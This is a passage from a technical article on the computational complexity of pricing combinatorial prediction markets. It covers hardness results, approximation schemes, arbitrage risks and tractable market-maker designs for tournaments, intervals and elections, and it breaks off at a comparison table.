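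Few people would place such an order to make money, but an LMSR accepts every order, so an operator who promises exact prices must provide them for these holdings too. The theorems don't establish how often hard positions arise in ordinary trading. The 2008 paper also includes an approximation for position bets.

### What the results of 2026 changed

#P-hardness makes polynomial-time pricing unlikely, but it doesn't say how much longer than polynomial the calculation must take. To argue for truly exponential time, theorists had to assume more, usually the exponential-time hypothesis or a counting version of it. OpenAI's algorithm refutes both, since it also counts solutions, and so does the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model found without human input.

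These algorithms also cover the formulas in the two-event theorem, since repeating one event turns a condition on two events into a condition on three. So they solve #2-SAT in less than exponential time. Exact two-event prices could still take exponential time because, as Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

Faster counting does not necessarily make pricing faster. Chen and colleagues' reduction turns a counting problem into a pricing problem, but an operator would need to turn a pricing problem into a counting problem. In an ordinary market the outcomes have unequal weights, and expressing those weights as a plain count takes extra variables, which can cancel the new algorithm's speedup. Similarly, Fortnow says the algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, because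 translating that problem into a formula adds too many variables.

Rankings have the same difficulty. A formula with one variable for each pair of horse and position has n² variables, which makes the new algorithm's time bound far worse than 2ⁿ. Aaronson gives 2ⁿ as roughly the best known upper bound for the permanent, and it is already far smaller than n!, the number of possible orders. For position bets on 20 horses, 2ⁿ is about a million, so a computer could finish in a fraction of a second a sum that would take 77 years if it went through every order. With 100 horses, both methods would take far too long.

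The new algorithm has no practical use for pricing in any case. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in the algorithm's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does more than try every possibility. For the version with the best bound, the threshold is 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits, so the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

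The November theorem about the permanent is more directly relevant to the cost function for position bets. The theorem, which Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s, is written VP ≠ VNP and concerns algebraic circuits, which are fixed schemes of additions and multiplications. Unlike the permanent, the determinant has polynomial-size circuits, even though it is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products.

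According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an n-by-n table needs at least about 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3) operations, up to a constant in the exponent. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly lower bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals n to the power (log n)^(1/3). Because this exponent grows with n, the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but it does so very slowly. If the unspecified constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the bound for 1,000 horses is about n to the power 2.15, or three million operations, while the best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

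The market's entries are always positive, but that doesn't help the operator. Two polynomials that agree for all positive numbers are the same polynomial, so a circuit that gave the right sum for every set of holdings would compute the permanent for any entries. So, without any unproved assumption, an operator who uses only additions and multiplications can't compute the sum inside the cost function in a polynomial number of steps.

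An ordinary program is less restricted. It receives numbers as strings of digits, which it can inspect, compare and round, and it can choose its next step based on the results. It also has to be correct only on the inputs it can receive. For example, x and x² are different polynomials, but they have the same value when x is 0 or 1. A program could therefore compute something other than the permanent that agrees with it on every table of 0s and 1s, and the November theorem would not apply.

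The last binary digit of the answer does have a shortcut of this kind. Adding a whole number to a total and subtracting it have the same effect on whether the total is odd or even, so the permanent of a 0-1 table is odd exactly when its determinant is odd. A program can therefore find the last digit in polynomial time. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the full count. Fortnow gives another reason for caution about carrying the theorem over to ordinary programs: algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean circuits. A fast randomized test can tell whether a polynomial-size algebraic circuit of modest degree computes anything other than zero. The corresponding question for Boolean circuits, whether any input makes the output true, is NP-complete even for very shallow circuits.

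A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out pricing these markets exactly in polynomial time, because fast exact pricing would solve every problem in NP. Fortnow wrote after the November result that such a proof "remains far out of reach for man or machine". The impossibility of fast exact pricing is formally a weaker claim than P ≠ NP, so it could be proved first.

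## Approximating the prices, and what the errors cost

Most traders would be happy with a price that is right to the nearest cent, and the #P-hardness of computing exact prices does not rule out a fast program that provides one. Such programs exist for some bets, but for others it is NP-hard to guarantee a price to within even 49 cents. An operator with a good approximation also has to worry about how much money traders can make from the approximation's errors.

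### Additive and relative error

An additive guarantee keeps a quote within a fixed amount of the true price, such as one cent, while a relative guarantee keeps it within a fixed percentage. The difference matters most for long parlays. If a parlay is worth a hundredth of a cent, a quote of one cent is a hundred times the true price, which the additive guarantee allows but a 2% relative guarantee would rule out.

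The usual standard for relative error is a fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme, or FPRAS. Xia (2012), in *Generalized Weighted Model Counting*, defines it as an algorithm that takes an input and an error rate ε and, with probability at least 3/4, returns an answer between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the true one. Its running time must be polynomial in the size of the input and 1/ε. Taking the median of repeated runs can cut the chance of failure to δ while multiplying the work by only about ln(1/δ). Improving accuracy takes more work, because each extra digit makes 1/ε ten times larger. An FPRAS can compute three or four digits of a price, but not the hundreds of digits that the #P-hardness proof for position bets relies on.

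Random sampling gives an additive guarantee. Drawing outcomes with the probabilities that the market assigns to them is the hard part, but a program that can do so can estimate a ticket's price as the fraction of draws in which the ticket pays. About 18,500 draws are enough to come within a cent at least 95% of the time.

### When large holdings turn pricing into optimization

The prices of position bets can be approximated with a fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS). In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed how to approximate the permanent of any matrix without negative entries, using a random walk through complete and nearly complete assignments. Their method applies here because the entries of the market matrix are always positive. A ticket's price is one entry times a ratio of two permanents, so if each permanent is within 1% of its true value,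 the price is within about 2%. For matrices of 0s and 1s, later versions take on the order of n⁷ steps, or about 10¹⁴ for 100 horses, compared with 10³⁰ for the best exact method.

An operator who bills for whole orders by taking the difference between two approximate costs needs a much smaller ε than one who only posts prices. The cost function is b times the logarithm of the permanent, so with b = 100, a 1% error in the permanent changes the cost by about $1, which is more than any single ticket can be worth.

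Prices for pair bets and two-event bets are harder to approximate, because traders can hold tickets that can't all pay. Suppose b = 10 and traders hold 300 tickets on "Ada beats Bolt", 200 on "Bolt beats Comet" and 100 on "Comet beats Ada". The order Ada, Bolt, Comet pays $500 and the next best pays $400, so the first has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the second. A "Comet beats Ada" ticket costs about a two-hundredth of a cent, and the other two cost almost a dollar each. Anyone can work out from these prices which finishing order pays the most.

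With many horses, finding an order with the maximum payout is NP-hard. Suppose a program could price every pair ticket to within 49 cents, and traders hold so many shares of each ticket on some list that the orders paying less than the maximum have less than 1% of the weight combined. If the program prices "Ada beats Bolt" at 50 cents or more, the true price is at least a cent, so at least one of the best orders has Ada ahead of Bolt. If it gives a lower price, the true price is below 99 cents, so at least one has Bolt ahead. Buying many shares of the matching ticket then fixes that pair, and repeating this for every pair produces a best order. So pricing pair bets to within 49 cents is NP-hard. Because no ticket's price exceeds $1, pricing to within 49% would also be pricing to within 49 cents, so pair bets have no FPRAS unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

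The same argument works for two-event bets, because finding the outcome that satisfies the most two-event conditions is also NP-hard. Relative approximation is hard here even when all the tickets can pay together. Dan Roth proved in 1996 that it is NP-hard to estimate the number of solutions of a 2-SAT formula within any constant factor. Pair bets are different, since there is an FPRAS for counting the finishing orders that fit a partial ranking.

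These results depend on holdings that are large compared with b. If the total payout to traders differs by only 3b between their best and worst outcomes, no outcome has more than about 20 times the weight of another, and a program can estimate the sum by averaging the weights of outcomes drawn uniformly at random. If the difference is 20b, the largest weight is 485 million times the smallest, and the number of draws needed can grow in proportion to that ratio. Raising b makes approximation easier, but the operator's maximum loss grows in proportion to b.

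### Conditional prices

Researchers in artificial intelligence had already met this obstacle in Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network describes a joint distribution with one table per event, listing its probability for each combination of outcomes of a few "parent" events. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate a conditional probability in such a network with an additive error below 1/2. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* adds that estimating it within a constant factor is also NP-hard.

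The proof can use the same method as for pair bets. It starts with a network of n coin flips and one further event F, which happens if the flips satisfy a given formula. An estimate of the probability that the first coin is heads, given F, identifies a value that the coin has in at least one solution. Fixing that value and repeating this for each remaining coin gives a complete solution, if there is one.

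The result carries over directly to a market that quotes prices for one event given another. Before anyone has traded, all outcomes have equal prices, so a program can estimate the price of any formula to within a cent by drawing outcomes with coin flips. The price of A given F is the price of "A and F" divided by the price of F. If F is worth a millionth of a cent, an error of one cent in each price leaves the ratio undetermined. More draws don't help much, because almost none of them will satisfy F. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that the number of samples a simple simulation needs is finite only if the probability is above zero, and that determining whether it is above zero is NP-hard.

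Large holdings of tickets on F have nearly the same effect as conditioning on F. As traders buy more of these tickets, the outcomes without F lose almost all their weight, and the other prices approach their values given F.

### Monte Carlo pricing

Rare events are manageable for some kinds of ticket. In *An Efficient Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Pricing Combinatorial Prediction Markets for Tournaments*, Xia and Pennock consider tickets that pay if at least one of several parlays wins, a form logicians call disjunctive normal form (DNF). Many of the bets in Predictalot, a Yahoo game on the US college basketball tournament, could be written this way. The tournament has 63 matches and about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ possible outcomes.

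The method adapts an algorithm that Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras designed for counting solutions. It samples only outcomes in which the ticket pays:

1. Add up the prices of the separate parlays to get a total G, which counts any overlap more than once.
2. Pick a parlay at random, with probability proportional to its price.
3. Draw an outcome in which that parlay wins.
4. Count how many of the parlays win in that outcome, and record G divided by this number.

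The average of the recorded values is an unbiased estimate of the ticket's price. For example, suppose a ticket on three fair coins pays if coins 1 and 2 are both heads or coins 1 and 3 are both heads. Each parlay is worth 25 cents, so G is 50 cents. The program records 25 cents in the half of the draws where both parlays win, and 50 cents in the other half. The average is 37.5 cents, the correct price, since the ticket pays in three of the eight outcomes. With k parlays, every recorded value lies between G/k and G, so the number of draws needed for a given relative error depends on k and not on how unlikely the parlays are. The same counting problem comes up in probabilistic databases and network reliability, and *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026) continues the work on faster algorithms for it.

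This FPRAS is consistent with the hardness results because it assumes that a Bayesian network summarising the effect of past trades is already available. Xia requires this network to be easy to compute with and to give every outcome a probability within a constant factor of its market price. After heavy trading in overlapping tickets, such a network may not exist. The guarantee is weaker for tickets that pay only if every condition on a list holds. A program can price the opposite ticket and subtract from a dollar, but if the original ticket is worth a tenth of a cent, a 1% error in the opposite ticket's price is about a cent, or ten times the original's value. Xia says it is not yet clear how well the general method works in practice.

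Papireddygari and colleagues apply sampling to a different market maker, which sets its cost C so that the average of ln(C − qᵢ) over all outcomes stays constant. They prove that computing its exact prices is also #P-hard. Their approximation repeatedly guesses C, estimates the average from random outcomes, and adjusts the guess. Random draws would usually miss the few outcomes with the most shares, which can dominate the average, so a separate routine must find the largest holding and count the outcomes that have it. For two-event bets, finding the largest holding is the NP-hard optimization problem again, although they note that existing solvers often do well on it.

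The method guarantees the total cost to within a factor of 1 + 2ε, and the price of one share is a small difference between two such totals. If the total is $10,000, guaranteeing that difference to the nearest cent requires ε to be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. By the paper's formula, each step then requires roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ draws. When the separate routine is too slow for a market, a fallback method is available, but it can be wrong by a factor of 64, which Papireddygari and colleagues say "can be catastrophic" for the operator.

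### A market maker borrowed from online learning

The approximation for position bets that Chen and colleagues published in 2008 has a guarantee about money instead of accuracy. It builds on a similarity between the LMSR and the Weighted Majority algorithm, a method for deciding which of several experts to follow. In each round, every expert suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If Lᵢ is expert i's total loss so far, and all experts began with equal weights, the weight is

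wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−ηLⱼ)

This is the LMSR price formula, with outcomes as experts and qᵢ/b in place of −ηLᵢ. Buying shares in an outcome raises its price, just as a small loss raises an expert's weight relative to the others. To keep the losses between 0 and 1, the operator cuts every order into slices of at most d shares, and charges for each slice at the price posted before that slice is bought.

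The algorithm's regret is its own total loss minus that of the best expert. In the market, this becomes the most the operator might have to pay out, minus the money collected. With N outcomes and T slices, the standard bound on regret limits the operator's loss to

b ln N + 4d²T/b

For a given set of orders, halving d doubles T, so the second term shrinks towards zero as the slices get smaller, leaving the LMSR's usual maximum loss.

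A race with n horses has n! outcomes, which is too many experts to track. David Helmbold and Manfred Warmuth's PermELearn algorithm tracks an n-by-n table instead, and Chen and colleagues use this table as a price list. The entry in row i and column j is the price of "horse i finishes in position j", and every entry starts at 1/n. When a trader buys x shares of a ticket, the program multiplies that ticket's entry by exp(x/b). It then rescales each row to sum to 1, does the same for each column, and repeats until all the row and column sums are as close to 1 as required.

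Suppose three horses race, b = 100, and a trader buys 109.86 shares of "Ada finishes first", which triples that entry. As the program alternates between rows and columns, the entry goes from 0.60 to 0.47 to 0.51, then settles at 0.50.

| Ticket | Exact LMSR price | Price in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Ada finishes first | 60 cents | 50 cents |
| Ada finishes second | 20 cents | 25 cents |
| Bolt finishes first | 20 cents | 25 cents |
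| Bolt finishes second | 40 cents | 37.5 cents |

The two sets of prices differ by up to 10 cents after a single purchase, and Chen and colleagues do not bound the difference. But both sets are coherent. Any table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted average of complete finishing orders, so some probability distribution over orders agrees with it.

As the slices shrink, the operator's maximum loss approaches bn ln n, compared with b ln n! for the exact LMSR. For 20 horses and b = 100, these are $5,991 and $4,234. The difference is always less than b per horse. Running a separate LMSR for each position would also risk bn ln n, but the prices in those markets could be inconsistent. For example, Ada could be priced at 60 cents to finish first and 60 cents to finish second.

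If the slices stay at a fixed size, the bound has an extra term proportional to d²nT/b, which grows with every slice traded. In the two-day rain market, suppose b = 100 and each slice is 10 shares. A trader buys 110 shares of "A and B" and then sells them back. The market charges for each slice at the price before the purchase raises it, and pays for each slice at the price before the sale lowers it. The trader therefore makes $2.50 from the operator whether or not it rains. The market returns to its opening prices, so the trader can repeat the trade. If the market instead used the price after each slice, the error would favor the operator.

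### How traders profit from errors

Random errors in the quotes allow a similar cycle. Suppose a ticket's true price is 50 cents, and each request produces a fresh quote of either 49 or 51 cents, equally likely. A trader asks until the quote is 49, buys a share, asks until it is 51, and sells. This takes four requests on average and earns two cents without any view on the event. In an exact LMSR, buying pushes the price up until there is nothing left to gain, which limits the operator's loss. Here each sale undoes the purchase before it, so the trader can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

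Hanson warned in 2003 that accepting bets at approximate probabilities could turn the operator into a "money pump". Even errors that never change are a risk if a trader can find a pattern in them, such as an "Ada or Bolt wins" ticket that always costs more than "Ada wins" and "Bolt wins" tickets together. Hanson thought such patterns might be hard to find, the gains might be small, and a watchful operator might notice, but he doubted this would reassure whoever was paying for the market. Allowing bets only at exactly computed prices would solve the problem but would exclude many of the bets people most want to make.

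Papireddygari and colleagues point out that their method recalculates the cost from the current holdings after every trade, so an error in one quote doesn't affect the next. This prevents gradual drift but not the cycle, which can continue with new errors alone. If estimates are always within a cent of the true price, the operator can stop the cycle with a spread, selling at one cent above the estimate and buying at one cent below. Traders whose beliefs fall inside the spread then have no reason to trade, so their information doesn't enter the price.

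### Errors that cost the operator nothing extra

A market can allow some incoherent prices without increasing the operator's maximum loss. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) credits *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010) with identifying which ones. The result applies when all prices come from a single convex cost function, so that buying something never lowers its price. It holds provided that the function allows every coherent set of prices and the opening prices are coherent.

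Suppose an operator prices "rain" and "no rain" separately. Each opens at 50 cents and rises by half a cent for every share bought. A first trader buys 60 shares of "rain" for $39, which raises its price to 80 cents and leaves "no rain" at 50. A second trader then sells 30 shares of each for a total of $34.50. Exactly one of the two outcomes will occur, and each share of it pays $1, so the second trader owes $30 and makes $4.50 whatever happens.

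This profit comes from the first trader, who would have been $4.50 better off in either weather by buying 30 shares of "rain" and selling 30 of "no rain". After the second trader's sale, the operator has the same holdings and money as if the first trader had done that. The operator's maximum loss is $50, the same as if it had forced the two prices to add up to a dollar.

Excluding some coherent prices can expose a market's operator to unlimited losses. If the operator never lets a price rise above 95 cents, anyone who knows that the event will happen can buy as many shares as they like and make at least five cents on each. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the operator's loss is unbounded whenever the allowed prices exclude the prices that would be correct if some outcome were certain.

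The table of prices for position bets also fits this framework. The rescaled table P maximizes Σ Pᵢⱼqᵢⱼ − b Σ Pᵢⱼ ln Pᵢⱼ among all tables whose rows and columns sum to 1, and the maximum value is a convex cost function. An operator who charged the change in this function, instead of billing slice by slice, would keep the bn ln n loss limit for orders of any size.

The theorem doesn't cover quotes with fresh random errors, because independent sampling errors, however small, break the rule that a round trip of trades costs exactly nothing.

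## Market designs that stay computable by restricting bets or coherence

An operator can avoid sampling errors in the quotes by running a market simple enough to price exactly. The usual way is to sell fewer kinds of ticket, which can keep the LMSR's prices coherent and quick to compute. An operator who wants to sell almost any ticket can instead enforce only some of the logical relations between prices.

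### Bets on a knockout tournament

Chen, Goel and Pennock (2008) showed in *Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments* that an LMSR can price a useful set of bets on knockout tournaments exactly in polynomial time. Traders can bet that a team wins a given game, that it wins the game if it gets that far, or that it beats a particular opponent if the two meet.

The program stores the market's prices as a Bayesian network with one table per game. The network runs backwards from the final, so each earlier game's table lists each team's probability of winning that game given each possible winner of the next one.

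A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose Ada plays Bolt in one semi-final and Comet plays Dart in the other, with b = 100. Traders buy 109.86 shares of "Ada wins the final" and the same number of "Comet wins the final", which triples the weight of every outcome in which either wins the title. The prices now give Ada a 60% chance of winning her semi-final if Comet wins the other one, but 67% if Dart does. The trades have linked the two semi-finals, although nobody bet on a link, and a network that began with two independent semi-finals couldn't represent this. The link disappears once the champion is known. If Ada wins the title, for example, Comet and Dart are equally likely to have been the other finalist. A network that begins with the final therefore needs no extra tables.

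For 64 teams, the tables hold 8,000 numbers in total. A bet on one game changes only the tables for the games on the path from that game through the final, at most six. The charge for an order is also easy to compute, because x shares of a ticket with price p cost b ln(1 − p + p exp(x/b)). Pricing becomes #P-hard again if traders can combine conditions on many games in one ticket.

### Bets that fit a network

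*Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock and Xia, 2012) extended the method beyond tournaments. Buying a ticket applies the same multiplier to the weight of every outcome in which it pays. If the ticket concerns only events that the network links directly to one another, the program can apply that multiplier by updating the existing tables. Pennock and Xia called such tickets structure-preserving and identified all of them for decomposable networks, whose groups of directly linked events fit together in a tree.

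Suppose traders bet on the weather over fifty days, and each ticket concerns either one day or two neighbouring days. A program can go through the days in order, keeping one running total for the weight of all histories that end with a wet day and another for those that end with a dry day. If traders hold 109.86 shares each of "rain on Monday and Tuesday" and "rain on Tuesday and Wednesday", and b = 100, then each pair triples the weight of every outcome in which both of its days are wet.

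| Day | Total ending wet | Total ending dry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 3 × 1 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Wednesday | 3 × 4 + 2 = 14 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

Rain on Wednesday therefore costs 14/20 of a dollar, or 70 cents. Fifty days take about 200 multiplications, although there are 2⁵⁰ outcomes.

Two-event bets are #P-hard to price in general, but pricing is tractable here because the links form a chain. A bet on Monday and Wednesday together would require the program to keep separate totals for wet and dry Mondays, which doubles the work, and many overlapping bets can double it repeatedly. The work grows in proportion to the number of linked groups, but exponentially with the size of the largest group.

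### Bets on totals

A total can be easy to price even if it depends on every event. Guo and Pennock (2009), in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets for Event Hierarchies*, studied values arranged in a fixed tree, where each node is a weighted sum of the values below it. In a US presidential election, for example, a party's electoral votes are a sum over fifty states and the District of Columbia, each with a preset number of votes.

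To handle bets on the national total, a program can add the states one at a time and record the combined weight of the outcomes that lead to each running total. The total can take only 539 values, from 0 to 538, so about 55,000 steps cover all 2⁵¹ outcomes. A bet on the national total then multiplies the weight of each total on which it pays.

Pricing becomes NP-hard if traders can choose their own weights. Even before anyone has traded, a ticket that pays out if the weighted total is exactly T has a price above zero only if some of the chosen weights add up to T, and determining whether they do is the NP-complete subset-sum problem. Guo and Pennock prove that pricing is also NP-hard if traders can choose which events to add up, even when every weight is 1.

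The fast method becomes impractical for large values, because its running time grows with their size and not just with their number of digits. Guo and Pennock built a prototype market on web traffic, where page views can run into the billions, so they had to restrict the endpoints of bets to multiples of a fixed step.

### Bets on where a number falls

Financial traders often want to bet on a single number, such as the opening value of the S&P 500. Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, designed an LMSR for tickets that pay if the number falls in an interval the trader chooses. Their example has 524,288 possible values, one for each cent up to a cap. The options then on sale for the index allowed only about 1,500 intervals.

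The program keeps a tree in which each node covers an interval and its two children cover the two parts of it. A node stores one factor, for tickets sold on its whole interval, and a total weight:

total = factor × (total of left child + total of right child)

Suppose the number can be any whole number from 0 to 7, and b = 100. A trader buys 109.86 shares of "0 to 3", which triples four weights. The program stores a single factor of 3 at the node for the lower half, whose total rises from 4 to 12. Another trader then buys 69.31 shares of "2 to 5", which doubles four weights. Two nodes, "2 to 3" and "4 to 5", cover this interval, so the program stores a factor of 2 at each. The lower half's total becomes 3 × (2 + 4) = 18 and the upper half's becomes 4 + 2 = 6. The ticket on "2 to 5" now costs (3 × 4 + 4)/24 of a dollar, or 67 cents.

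A quote or a trade needs only a few nodes at each level of the tree. A tree over 524,288 values has about 19 levels, and the program creates nodes only for endpoints that traders have used. The prices are exact LMSR prices, so they are fully coherent. The operator's maximum loss is still b ln N, where N is the number of values. With b = 100, the maximum loss is $1,317, and it rises by $69.31 each time the operator doubles the precision.

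### Pricing as a geometry problem

Hossain, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities*, explain this speed by translating LMSR pricing into a standard problem in computational geometry. Each outcome is a point with a weight, and each ticket is a region. To quote a price, the program adds up the weights in the ticket's region (a range query). To record a purchase, it multiplies all the weights in that region by the same factor (a range update). Any data structure that does both quickly gives a fast market maker.

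How quickly a program can do this depends on the tickets' VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of outcomes that the tickets can divide in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of two, because an interval can contain both of two values, either one alone, or neither, but it can't contain the highest and lowest of three values without the middle one. If the VC dimension stays bounded as the market grows, the time for each quote or trade grows more slowly than N.

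Suppose traders bet on two share prices at once, with tickets such as "Amazon opens between $190 and $200 and Google between $180 and $190". The method of Hossain and colleagues then takes time on the order of √N, where N is the number of possible price combinations, or N^(1−1/d) for d prices. With 524,288 values for each share, N is about 275 billion and √N is 524,288, which is far more than 19 steps but still feasible.

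An LMSR market on two share prices probably can't be made much faster. Hossain and colleagues show that if its running time grew more slowly than every power of N, computers could multiply two m-by-m matrices in little more than m² steps, whereas the best algorithm they cite takes about m^2.37. This obstacle is specific to the logarithmic rule. Under a quadratic scoring rule, purchases add to the weights instead of multiplying them, and the running time for two share prices grows only as a power of log N.

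For combinations of many yes-or-no events, N grows exponentially with the number of events, so a running time of √N is still exponential. Hossain and colleagues also prove that when the VC dimension is unbounded, as it is for logical formulas and for pair bets on horses, no general method can beat a time proportional to N. But their definition lets the market open at any prices, so the input can be a separate number for each outcome. Faster methods exist when the market opens at equal prices. For pair bets on n horses, a program can build the finishing order one horse at a time and keep a single total for each set of horses already placed. This takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, which is still exponential but far fewer than the n! possible finishing orders.

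### Allowing a larger set of prices

Abernethy and colleagues design a market maker around the bets an operator wants to sell. For position bets, the conditions on the rows and columns of the price table guarantee coherence. Nobody knows a comparably short list of conditions for pair bets, and testing whether an arbitrary list of pair prices is coherent is NP-hard.

Their market for pair bets enforces only three simple kinds of condition. No price may be negative. "Ada beats Bolt" and "Bolt beats Ada" must together cost $1, and likewise for every other pair. For any three horses, "Ada beats Bolt", "Bolt beats Comet" and "Comet beats Ada" must together cost at least $1, because at least one of them will pay. A race with 20 horses has 190 pairs and 2,280 conditions on threes, so the optimization problem is manageable. Every coherent list of prices meets these conditions. With up to four horses,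 every list that meets them is also coherent, but Nimrod Megiddo found incoherent prices for 13 horses that meet them all.

Let Π be the set of price lists that the operator allows, and let q be the list of traders' holdings. The market maker chooses the list x in Π that maximizes x·q − R(x), where x·q is the value of the holdings at prices x and R is a convex function that the operator selects in advance. The maximum is the cost function:

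C(q) = max over x in Π of [x·q − R(x)]

The LMSR is the case in which Π contains every probability distribution over outcomes and R(x) = b Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ.

The limit on the operator's loss follows from this formula. Let v be the list of payouts once the outcome is known, with 1 for each ticket that pays and 0 for each that doesn't. The operator owes v·q and has collected C(q) − C(0). Since v is one of the price lists in Π, the maximum C(q) is at least v·q − R(v). The operator's loss is therefore at most R(v) + C(0), which equals R(v) minus the smallest value of R in Π. This limit doesn't depend on how much anyone trades.

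The opening prices minimize R. If they are coherent, adding incoherent lists to Π does not change the limit. Earlier traders pay for any arbitrage, as in the market on rain and no rain.

For pair bets, the operator could set R to λ/2 times the sum of the squared distances of the prices from 50 cents. With λ = 200, a price rises by half a cent per share until it meets one of the conditions. The operator can lose at most λ/8, or $25, per pair, which comes to $4,750 for 20 horses.

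### Removing arbitrage after each trade

Every quote in the market for pair bets requires solving an optimization problem. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012), in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, wanted instant quotes on a much wider range of tickets, including any parlay on the US states. A parlay can pick the Democrat, pick the Republican or place no bet in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, so there are 3⁵¹ parlays, or about 2 × 10²⁴.

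Their solution was to separate quoting prices from removing arbitrage. Small LMSR markets quote the prices. Each state has a two-outcome market, each pair of states has a four-outcome market, and each longer parlay has a market on whether it pays. Left alone, these markets would allow contradictory prices, as the betting exchange Intrade did in 2012, when "Romney to sweep the first five primaries" could cost more than "Romney to win Iowa", the first of the five. A second program therefore looks for contradictions and makes trades that remove them.

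Suppose "Democrats win Ohio" costs 50 cents, and buyers have pushed "Democrats win Ohio, Pennsylvania and Florida" up to 60 cents. With b = 100 in both markets, the program buys 20.27 shares of the first ticket for $10.65 and sells 20.27 shares of the second for $11.66. Both prices are now 55 cents. If the parlay pays, the Ohio ticket pays too, so these trades cannot lose money. The operator recovers at least the $1.02 that an arbitrageur would otherwise have taken. The trades also carry information from one market to the other, since demand for the parlay has raised the price of Ohio.

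There are too many possible contradictions to check them all, and finding arbitrage is NP-hard even among two-event bets. The program therefore looks for particular kinds of contradiction, such as a parlay that costs more than one of its parts, and adds each constraint only when it finds a violation. This method, called constraint generation, can leave some arbitrage in the market.

Each small market adds to the operator's maximum loss only once someone has traded in it. The operator can keep the total bounded, however many markets open, by using a smaller b for more complicated tickets.

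Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock tested the design on more than 300,000 probability estimates from a Princeton survey about the 2008 presidential election. Removing arbitrage made the market better at combining the respondents' information. The survey data are suited to testing this, but they provide little evidence about how the market would withstand determined arbitrageurs, because the respondents weren't trying to make money from inconsistent prices. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* describes a public market that the team built on the same design for the 2012 elections. Users could construct any of millions of predictions about races for president, senator and governor.

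With interval bets, a similar method removes all arbitrage. Dudík, Wang and colleagues run one LMSR on which half of the range the number falls in, another on which quarter, and so on. After each trade, the program makes the price of every interval equal the total price of its parts and passes the arbitrage profit on to the trader. This takes time proportional to log N. Each level has its own b, so the operator can spend less on fine detail. If b is 50 for halves and is cut in half at each finer level, the operator's maximum loss is $138.63 at any precision, but small trades move the finest prices a long way.

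### Using an integer-programming solver

Kroer and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, set out to remove all arbitrage from markets on almost any kind of ticket, so that traders would be rewarded for information rather than computing power. The operator describes the possible outcomes by linear constraints on variables that are each 0 or 1. After a trade, a program searches for the coherent prices closest to the current ones, using a distance derived from the market's cost function.

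It finds them with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm:

1. Start with the payouts of one or more complete outcomes, and average them to get a list of prices.
2. Work out which direction of change would bring this list closer to the current prices fastest.
3. Ask an integer-programming solver for the complete outcome that lies furthest in that direction.
4. Mix a little of that outcome into the average, and repeat from step 2.

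An average of complete outcomes is coherent by definition, so every intermediate list of prices is coherent. The solver only has to find a best outcome. This is NP-hard in general, but Kroer and colleagues expected modern solvers to handle ordinary markets.

In a test on real bets on the 2010 US college basketball tournament, the method ran fast enough to be practical and made the prices more accurate. However, it has no guaranteed limit on its running time, and one tournament can't show how often other markets would produce problems too hard for the solver.

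### A market maker with a fixed maximum loss

The constant log utility market maker, which Papireddygari and colleagues studied, replaces the LMSR's formula instead. It keeps the average of ln(C − qᵢ) constant, where C − qᵢ is the amount the operator has left if outcome i happens. None of these amounts can reach zero, because its logarithm would pull the average down without limit. An operator who starts with C₀ dollars therefore can't lose more than C₀, however many outcomes there are.

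With two outcomes and C₀ = $100, the two amounts always multiply to 10,000. If traders push the price of rain to 99 cents, the operator will have $10.05 if it rains, a loss of $89.95, and $994.99 if it doesn't. The cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap uses the same product rule.

For a market on fifty states, an LMSR with b = 100 could lose $3,466, while this market maker could still lose only $100. It can also add outcomes during trading. But traders earn less for their information. A trader who could pick the right outcome from the 2⁵⁰ possibilities would make up to $3,466 in the LMSR market and less than $100 in this one.

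Exact prices are #P-hard under this formula too, and interval bets are harder to price than under the LMSR. In an LMSR, a purchase multiplies the total weight of a block of values by one factor. With this formula, every trade changes C, which changes each term ln(C − qᵢ) by a different amount.

Papireddygari and colleagues prove that a program that reads the holdings one value at a time needs at least N steps to price an interval exactly. A program can avoid this bound by grouping the values between neighbouring endpoints, which all have the same holdings, but its running time still grows with the number of endpoints traders have used. For approximate prices, the paper uses a tree like the one for the LMSR to track the largest holding and how many values share it. The tree takes logarithmic time to update and stores the information the sampling method needs.

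### The designs compared

In this table, N is the number of outcomes. The LMSR losses assume equal opening prices.

| Design | Bets allowed | Coherence guaranteed | Worst-case loss | Running time |
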